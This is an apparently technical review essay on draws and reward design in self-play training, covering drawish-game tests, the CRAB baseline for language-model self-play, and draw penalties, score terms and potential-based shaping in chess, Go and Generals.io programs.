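The only decrease, from 7.4% to 5.3%, may be due to chance. In a separate measurement, Li and colleagues used batches of about 15 games. If each training step also contained about 15 games, 20 steps would contain about 300, too few to distinguish a difference of two percentage points from chance.

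### Tests that reject drawish games

Every generated game has to pass tests before it enters the training set, and two of them concern draws. The first plays 80 matches of the game with random moves. It excludes the game if all the matches are draws, or if the first player wins less than 10% or more than 90% of the decisive matches. In the second, the simple reference programs play 40 matches, each maximising its own score. At least 25% of these matches must be decisive, and negotiators must complete at least one trade for every two matches.

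These tests rejected few games directly. The first test rejected one game because the first player had only 5.4% of the wins. The second rejected one of 80 proposals, a negotiation in which the programs made 0.23 trades per game and only 20% of games had a winner. The tests may still have shaped other games, because GPT-5's instructions described the trading requirement and GPT-5 could revise a failing game up to five times.

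But SPIRAL's own three games pass every test that applies to them, so the tests cannot explain why those games produced more draws than the new ones. Tic-tac-toe passes because random players and simple programs make mistakes, although perfect play always ends in a draw. A test for games that produce more draws as players train would need stronger players. On small boards, a program could calculate the minimax value instead and reject the game if it is 0.

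### The CRAB baseline

SPIRAL's running average works poorly when training includes hundreds of variants and visits each only a few times. CRAB combines the current batch with a prediction from other games:

b = (K·ȳ + 4m) / (K + 4).

Here ȳ is the average return in the K other games of the same variant from the same seat, and m is a prediction based on the game's rules, its size and the seat, fitted to earlier batches. The model plays each chosen variant five times per step, so K is usually 4 and the two estimates have equal weight. With a frozen model from step 120, CRAB's mean squared error was 0.096, compared with 0.240 for the batch average alone and 0.129 for the prediction alone.

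The training then also subtracts half of V, an estimate of the current position's value between −1 and +1:

advantage = R − b − V/2.

In grid games, V is the result of perfect play if the next two moves settle the game, and otherwise the average result of 16 random continuations. If all five games of a variant end in draws and m is +0.2, then ȳ is 0 and b is +0.1. A draw then counts against a move from a good position (V = +0.6), giving it an advantage of −0.4, and in favour of a move from a bad position (V = −0.6), giving it an advantage of +0.2.

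Because of these adjustments, no advantage in the training logs was exactly zero. Li and colleagues caution that this does not prove there was anything to learn. In the CRAB runs, 4% to 13% of groups consisted of games with identical returns. The researchers logged this share only for CRAB, so there is no figure for SPIRAL's games, where draws were most common.

### Is tic-tac-toe responsible?

Li and colleagues attribute the rise on SPIRAL's games to models that learn to play them to a draw, and name tic-tac-toe as the example. But their draw rates pool all three games. If each game supplies a third of the total, very different combinations give the same rate, as these invented numbers show:

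| Explanation | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation | Pooled draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect tic-tac-toe | 80% | 3% | 4% | 29% |
| Refusal to trade | 15% | 3% | 69% | 29% |
| Some of each | 45% | 12% | 30% | 29% |

The final draw rates fit the tic-tac-toe explanation well. If the other two games never ended in draws, perfect tic-tac-toe would produce a pooled draw rate of 33%, and the observed 25% to 31% would mean that 75% to 92% of tic-tac-toe games were draws. The rates would fit equally well if all the draws came from negotiation instead.

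Tic-tac-toe draws can also increase because models stop making illegal moves. A game that no longer ends with an illegal move can end in a draw, even if neither player is close to perfect. In the original SPIRAL experiment, games lasted 1.69 moves on average before training. Nobody can complete a line before the fifth move, so invalid answers probably decided many of those games. By the end of training, the average was 9.55 moves. The models that Li and colleagues used had already learned from a larger model's games, so they probably made fewer such errors. But on unfamiliar grid games, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on SPIRAL's games still lost a quarter of its games by choosing an occupied square or exceeding the length limit.

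Nagar and Tan (2026) show in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* that small models can remain far from perfect play even when training supplies the right answers. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on single tic-tac-toe positions. A minimax program calculated the best moves, and the models earned rewards for naming one, for choosing a legal move, and for using the correct format. The trained models named a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setup. The strongest model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words. The models chose corresponding moves on rotated or reflected versions of the same board little more than half the time.

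This method treats draws differently from self-play. When a draw is the best result available, a move that holds it earns the full reward. In self-play without a search, that move earns the game's return of 0, as does every other move in a drawn game. The training positions also include many that two good players would never reach.

An accuracy of 76% over all positions does not determine how often a model draws against a copy of itself. If the first eight moves of a full game each had an independent 76% chance of being correct, only about 11% of games would be free of mistakes. But two copies tend to repeat the same few lines, and a model that plays those lines correctly can draw far more often, even if it plays badly in other positions.

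### Why negotiators may refuse to trade

In Simple Negotiation, a trade can benefit both players, since each can receive goods it values more than the ones it gives away, but the player who gains more wins. Suppose the first player gives eight units of wheat for one unit of gold. The first player values wheat at 4 and gold at 44, and so gains 44 − 32 = 12. The second values wheat at 6 and gold at 38, and so gains 48 − 38 = 10. If no other trade follows, the first player wins, so a second player who knew both sets of values would have refused.

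In the actual game, each player knows only its own values, but the problem remains. Suppose the game allows one trade, and each player's gain from it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. If the opponent accepts every trade, a player should accept only with a gain above 10, because otherwise the opponent has probably gained more. If the opponent adopts the same rule, its gain is between 10 and 20 whenever it accepts, so the player needs a gain above 15. The next thresholds are 17.5 and 18.75, and eventually no gain is large enough. In self-play, two copies that keep adapting to each other could raise their thresholds in the same way until they stop trading.

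A player who refuses every offer and makes none can also guarantee a draw, because the holdings never change. If the rules allow both players to do this, the game's minimax value is 0 whatever the goods are worth.

Li and colleagues encountered a simpler form of this deadlock. In one generated negotiation game, every available swap reduced the value of at least one side's holdings under the game's scoring. Programs that maximised the value of their own holdings never traded and every game was a draw, which is why the test counts trades.

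The test does not cover the competitive version of the problem, because its programs maximise their own holdings and ignore the opponent's. In the wheat and gold example, the second program would accept a gain of 10 and lose the game. Training rewards the model only for finishing ahead, so a model that learns to do this may refuse trades that the test programs accept.

Some evidence suggests that the 4-billion-parameter model trained on SPIRAL's games did not refuse to trade entirely. It won 51% of best-of-three negotiation series against another language model, on variants it had not seen in training. An invalid reply counted as a loss, so some of these wins may have come without a successful trade. A model might also trade with a different opponent but not with a copy of itself.

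Refusal to trade could even explain much of the difference between the two sets of games. Negotiation is one of SPIRAL's three games, but at most four of the 22 new games in self-play, or 18%. If most negotiations ended without a trade and games came up equally often, the draw rates could approach those in the table even if tic-tac-toe never ended in a draw. Separate draw rates for each game would show how much of the difference comes from negotiation. They could be calculated from information already in the training program, since its baselines depend on which game the model is playing.

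### Do more draws mean smaller gains in reasoning?

Li and colleagues tested the models on 13 sets of reasoning questions after self-play. The table shows how many percentage points the average score changed compared with the same model before self-play.

| Model | SPIRAL's games, SPIRAL's baseline | New games, SPIRAL's baseline | New games, CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.9 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
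| Qwen3-8B-Base | +0.4 | +1.7 | +2.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | +1.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

With the same baseline, three of the four models gained more on SPIRAL's games than on the new ones, although their final draw rates were more than twice as high there. On the new games, every model did better with CRAB than with SPIRAL's baseline. For three of the models, the two baselines led to final draw rates within 1.4 percentage points of each other, so draws cannot explain the difference that the choice of baseline made.

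The 4-billion-parameter model's results during training also support this. When trained on SPIRAL's games, its reasoning score rose steadily while its draw rate went from 7% to 25%. When trained on the new games with SPIRAL's baseline, its score was below its starting point for most of the run, despite fewer draws, probably because it practiced each game less. At 128 decisions per step, a run contains 25,600 decisions, which is about 8,500 for each of three games but only about 1,200 for each of 22. With 22 games, the running average for a single variant is therefore based on very few results.

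The scores and draw rates also come from different points in training. The scores come from selected checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. For SPIRAL's baseline on the new games, the best checkpoint was usually within the first 40 steps, while the final draw rates come from steps 181 to 200. Picking the best of several checkpoints can also make a fluctuating run look like an improvement.

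In theory, draw rates of this size should have only a modest effect on training overall. If wins are balanced between the seats, the limit on the expected update is 83% of its value without draws when 31% of games are drawn, and 94% when 12% are. But if the draws are concentrated in tic-tac-toe and 92% of its games are drawn, the limit for that game falls to 28%, while the limits for poker and negotiation stay the same. The model would then learn little from tic-tac-toe but still learn from the other two games.

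Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on single games and on combinations, which offers a rough check of whether drawn games waste training. The model's average on their eight reasoning tests was 43.4% after Kuhn poker alone, 41.3% after tic-tac-toe alone and 40.0% after negotiation alone. Adding tic-tac-toe to poker lowered the average to 41.3%, which fits that idea, but adding negotiation as well raised it to 44.5%, the highest of these results. Without draw rates for these runs, the differences may simply reflect what the games teach. Poker, for example, requires calculating probabilities, as do some mathematics questions.

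The two projects show that reasoning scores can improve even when up to about 31% of self-play games end in draws. They cannot show how much larger the gains would have been with fewer draws, because the projects use different games, different numbers of games, different amounts of practice per game and different starting models. A direct test would keep all of these the same and change only the share of drawn games in each training batch, for instance by replacing some draws with decisive games of the same kind.

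## What a win-draw-loss reward leaves out

A return of +1, 0 or −1 depends only on whether a game is won, drawn or lost. In chess, a win in 30 moves counts the same as a win in 300, and in Go, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. Training only on results therefore doesn't favor faster or larger wins. Designers who care about speed or margin have to add that preference, and doing so can make the program win less often.

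### Slow wins in chess

Tomašev and colleagues scored every AlphaZero win as +1, so the program had no incentive to win quickly. Suppose three moves in an overwhelming position lead to certain wins after 5, 40 and 90 more moves. All three have the value +1, so small errors in the program's estimates decide which one it plays. The program only has to avoid delaying so long that the rules turn the win into a draw. In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

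The reward is also the same however the program wins, which explains why AlphaZero often stalemated its opponent instead of checkmating in the variant where stalemate wins. In the variant where players can capture their own pieces, a program far ahead could even take its own queen without lowering its return, as long as the position was still won.

Leela Chess Zero learned from results in the same way. Brausch reports in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* that in won endgames it gave away pieces for nothing until the 50-move limit came close, then played well and won. Capturing a sacrificed piece also restarts the 50-move count. Brausch, who wrote a chess program, bases this on his impression from using Leela, not on a count of games.

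Such play doesn't change the result if the position stays won. But a program that has given up most of its advantage has less protection against a later mistake. Long games also use computing time, and people studying how to win an endgame learn little from them.

Leela Chess Zero's developers later trained the network to predict how many plies remain in the game, as Haque (2021) describes. The search can use this prediction to add a bonus for shorter wins and longer losses. By default, the bonus is at most 0.03 and applies only when a position's value is above 0.80 or below −0.80, so it has no effect in balanced positions.

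Even this small bonus can make the program win less often. With the full bonus, a shorter line scores the same as a longer one whose value is 0.03 higher. By choosing the shorter line, the program could turn up to three wins per 100 games into draws, or 1.5 wins per 100 games into losses.

Discounting later rewards also favours quick wins. With a discount factor of 0.999 per ply, a win after 20 plies is worth 0.98 and a win after 100 plies is worth 0.90. The program would choose the quick line over a certain slow win even if the quick line ended in a draw in 7% of games. That is a much larger risk of a draw than Leela's bonus allows.

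### Points given away in Go

In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, whatever the margin. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) explains that AlphaGo and its successors play moves that lose points late in the game because all winning final positions have the same return.

Suppose one move keeps a lead of 20.5 points and wins 98% of the time, while another gives up most of the lead and wins 99% of the time. A program that maximises its chance of winning chooses the second. This is correct if only winning matters, because a simpler position with a small lead can be safer. But when every move wins, the program may give away points for no benefit. This is a drawback for people who use the program to find the best move. It is also a drawback in handicap games, where one side starts so far behind that all its moves may seem almost equally unlikely to win.

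Training on the score instead can lead a program to give up a certain win. Suppose a player can secure a win by 1.5 points, or take a risky line that wins by 19.5 points 40% of the time and loses by 4.5 points 60% of the time. The risky line averages 0.4 × 19.5 − 0.6 × 4.5 = +5.1 points, so a program that maximises its average score chooses it, even though that means losing most of these games.

Pasqualini and colleagues tested score-only training on a 9×9 board. They adapted Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, to predict the final margin instead of the probability of winning. They still selected networks by wins, replacing the old network only if the new one won at least 55% of 400 games against it. They stopped after 1.4 million self-play games, when 40 rounds of training had produced no successful replacement.

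The final program lost 14 of 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers. It reached clearly better positions several times. In some balanced positions, it lost because it tried to increase its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win.

The score-only network also played networks from SAI, a program by the same researchers that learns from wins and losses. It won 48% of its games against an SAI network rated about 3000, but only 15.5% against one rated about 3500. The comparison involves a single score-only training run, and the two programs differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The games against Metta are more direct evidence of the problem because they include the kind of gamble that maximising the score encourages.

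### KataGo's score term

KataGo combines the two objectives. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added the score to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games. If x is the final margin, the search maximises the average of

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board and x₀ is the margin that the network expects at the start of the search. The constant c sets the importance of the score. It was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that.

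The arctangent flattens for large margins, so the program gains little by trying for a huge win. The table shows how much the program gains from extra points on a 19×19 board with c = 0.4, if it is certain to get them. The last column gives the increase in win probability that would produce the same gain.

| Points above the expected margin | Added value | Equivalent increase in winning probability |
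|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 3 percentage points |
| 10 | 0.12 | 6 percentage points |
| 20 | 0.21 | 10 percentage points |
| 40 | 0.29 | 14 percentage points |

A certain win is always worth more than 0.6 and a certain loss less than −0.6, so the score term cannot make a certain loss worth more than a certain win. When the result is uncertain, however, the program may accept a lower chance of winning in return for more points. Wu did not test a version without the score term, so its effect on the number of wins is unknown. KataGo still played strongly with it, winning 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a leading program of the time, with equal amounts of search.

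KataGo's network also learns to predict the final margin and which player will own each point on the board. These extra targets give the network more to learn from each game without changing which result is better. After about two days of training, a version without them was rated 1139, compared with 1329 for the full program. That version needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

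Wu explains that the result alone does not show which part of the board decided the game. If the network misjudged one corner, the ownership target shows the error there. A drawn chess game could likewise provide extra targets, such as the number of moves remaining, without changing the value of a draw.

### Rewards that cancel over a whole game

Designers can also add rewards during play without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described one way to do this in 1999, called potential-based reward shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to every position. In Generals.io, for example, Φ might be higher when a player has a larger army than the opponent. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, give the added reward for moving from position s to position s′ as

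γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a better position earns a reward, and falling back costs the player a corresponding amount.

Over a game that passes through the positions s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If finished games have a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This number depends only on the starting position, so it shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

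Suppose γ = 1 and the potentials during a game are 0, 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0. The added rewards are +0.2, −0.3, +0.6 and −0.5, which sum to 0. The player receives feedback after every move, but a win is still worth +1.

Shaping can help because a move's training signal often comes from the rewards that follow it. With γ = 1, the shaped rewards from position sₜ onwards add up to R − Φ(sₜ), where R is the game's result. The potential acts like a baseline that depends on the position, so a win from a bad position counts for more than a win from a good one. Li and colleagues use the same form when they subtract V/2 in training language models.

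The argument also works for several agents if each player i has a separate potential Φᵢ. Player i's return changes by −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever the players do, so each player's best replies to the others stay the same, and so do the equilibria. In self-play, the designer can set the second player's potential to the negative of the first's, which keeps the added rewards zero-sum at every step.

Whether the shaping rewards cancel depends on the potential at the end of the game. If a finished game keeps a potential based on its final margin, the program's return includes that margin, which changes the objective. Shaping rewards that cancel cannot make a program prefer quick or large wins, because any reward for speed or margin cancels too.

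### Why a draw penalty changes the objective

If the potential Φ is 0 at the end of every game, potential-based shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to the returns of a win and a draw that start from the same position s₀. It therefore can't produce a draw penalty, which lowers the draw's return and leaves the win at +1.

The penalty shifts a policy's expected return by d times its draw rate, so it can change the ranking of policies that draw at different rates.

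| Policy | Wins | Draws | Losses | Expected return, d = 0 | Expected return, d = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 85% | 5% | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| Risky | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | −0.04 |

The cautious policy is better under ordinary scoring but worse with the penalty. More training will not remove this difference, because the two scoring rules reward different policies. In chess, perfect players would choose the same moves under both rules, but no program plays perfectly.

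The standing bonus in simulated sumo also changes the objective because it accumulates for as long as the agent stays upright. A potential-based version would reward the agent for getting up, penalize it for falling, and subtract any remaining bonus at the end of the match.

### Shaping in two Generals.io projects

Two projects on Generals.io seem to disagree about whether shaping is necessary. Straka and Schmid's agent learned to imitate moves from 16,320 human games, then trained by self-play. Without shaping, it soon spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking. Experienced players could defend against this and beat it.

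Straka and Schmid then added a potential based on each player's shares of land, army and castles, which produce new units. The shaped agent built up these advantages and avoided unnecessary risks. It won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped agent, equivalent to a lead of about 160 rating points.

The later project's final agent became superhuman without shaping. To compare the two rewards, Straka and colleagues trained four pairs of agents. Both agents in a pair started from the same random seed, but only one was trained with a potential based on army and land. The potential was 0 at the end of the game and γ was 1, so the added rewards cancelled exactly.

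During the first 1,500 training iterations, the shaped agents were slightly behind on average. After 24 hours, or about 5,000 iterations, they led by 150 points and won 75% of direct games. After 48 hours, their lead had fallen to 90 points and they won 65%.

After 48 hours, the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 points in two of the four pairs, while the difference in the other two was +2 and −1. Four pairs are too few to be sure whether the average lead shrank, or by how much. The evidence is clearer that shaping sped up learning during the first day.

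Both projects found that shaping helps by a similar amount when training is short. The proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not guarantee that training will reach that policy in a given time. The earlier agents trained for up to 36 hours on one graphics processor. The later project's final agent trained for seven days on four, using roughly ten times as many game frames as the agents in the comparison.

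The unshaped agent was aggressive because it had not learned the stated objective. Its attacks lost to good defenders, and the reward already counted those losses as −1. But in self-play it faced copies and earlier versions of itself, which may have defended poorly. It also had to learn better play from a single result at the end of a long game, whereas shaping rewarded material gains immediately.

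Extra training may not be the only reason the later agent avoided this problem. It also used a different network, started from random play instead of human games, and began with the players' bases close together. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to shrink further with more training, but they did not train a shaped agent for as long as the final one. A shaped agent might have reached the same strength sooner or ended up stronger.

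### Three kinds of reward problem

These examples involve three problems with different remedies. One is a reward that misstates the goal by favouring policies the designer considers worse. Training a Go program only on score does this if the designer wants it to win as often as possible. More training then makes the unwanted behaviour more consistent, so the designer has to change the reward.

A reward omits a preference when it gives the same return to results that the designer would rank differently. AlphaZero's reward, for example, gave the same return for quick and slow wins. More training cannot teach the preference because the returns don't depend on it. The designer can add a term for speed or margin, but has to decide how much weight to give it relative to winning.

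A reward can also be correct but hard to learn from, as in the earlier Generals.io project. The policy with the highest return is the one the designer wants, but training reaches it slowly or gets stuck. Potential-based shaping, easier starting positions, extra prediction targets and more computing power can all help without changing the goal.

The designer can tell these problems apart by asking what a program would do if it maximised the expected return perfectly. A perfect Generals.io player would not keep making attacks that good defenders can beat, so the aggression was a learning problem. A perfect chess player might still take 300 moves to win, so the reward lacks a preference for speed. A Go program that perfectly maximised its average score would still risk certain wins against a fallible opponent to score more points, so that reward doesn't match the goal of winning.

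### What kind of problem a draw penalty solves or creates

The same draw penalty can be right for one designer and wrong for another. The table is based on a penalty that gives both players the same negative value for a draw.

| Designer's aim | Draw value that fits the aim | Effect of penalising both players |
|---|---|---|
| Best results under ordinary chess scoring | 0 | Misstates the goal |
| Most points in a league with 3 for a win and 1 for a draw | −1/3 for each side | States the goal correctly if d = −1/3 |
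| Best results in Armageddon chess | −1 for White, +1 for Black | Misstates Black's goal |
| Fewer draws, even at some cost in results | Below 0 for both | Adds an omitted preference |
| Ordinary results from agents that have not learned to attack | 0 | May help learning, but misstates the goal |

If the aim is ordinary chess strength, frequent draws between excellent players do not show that the reward is wrong. If the draws leave too little to learn from, the designer can use unbalanced openings or extra prediction targets and keep the draw value at 0.

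A designer who wants to discourage draws has to choose the size of the penalty. At d = −0.02, a player choosing between two lines gives up at most 0.02 in expected return under ordinary scoring. At d = −1, it has no reason to play for a draw. The penalty is also the same for a timid draw and a hard-fought one, so if the designer wants attacking play, penalising every draw may also misstate that aim.

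A draw penalty can make early attacks worthwhile for sumo and Pommerman agents that learn to wait, but it also changes which policy is best once the agents have mastered those attacks. The designer could reduce the penalty to 0 as the agent improves, so the last part of training uses the intended returns. The agent would then need enough training without the penalty to unlearn gambles that made sense only with it.

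When a language model plays games to improve its reasoning, that goal does not determine how much a draw should be worth. A draw penalty would be useful if it improved the model's reasoning, even if it made the model worse at tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both gave draws a return of 0, so their experiments do not show whether a penalty would help.
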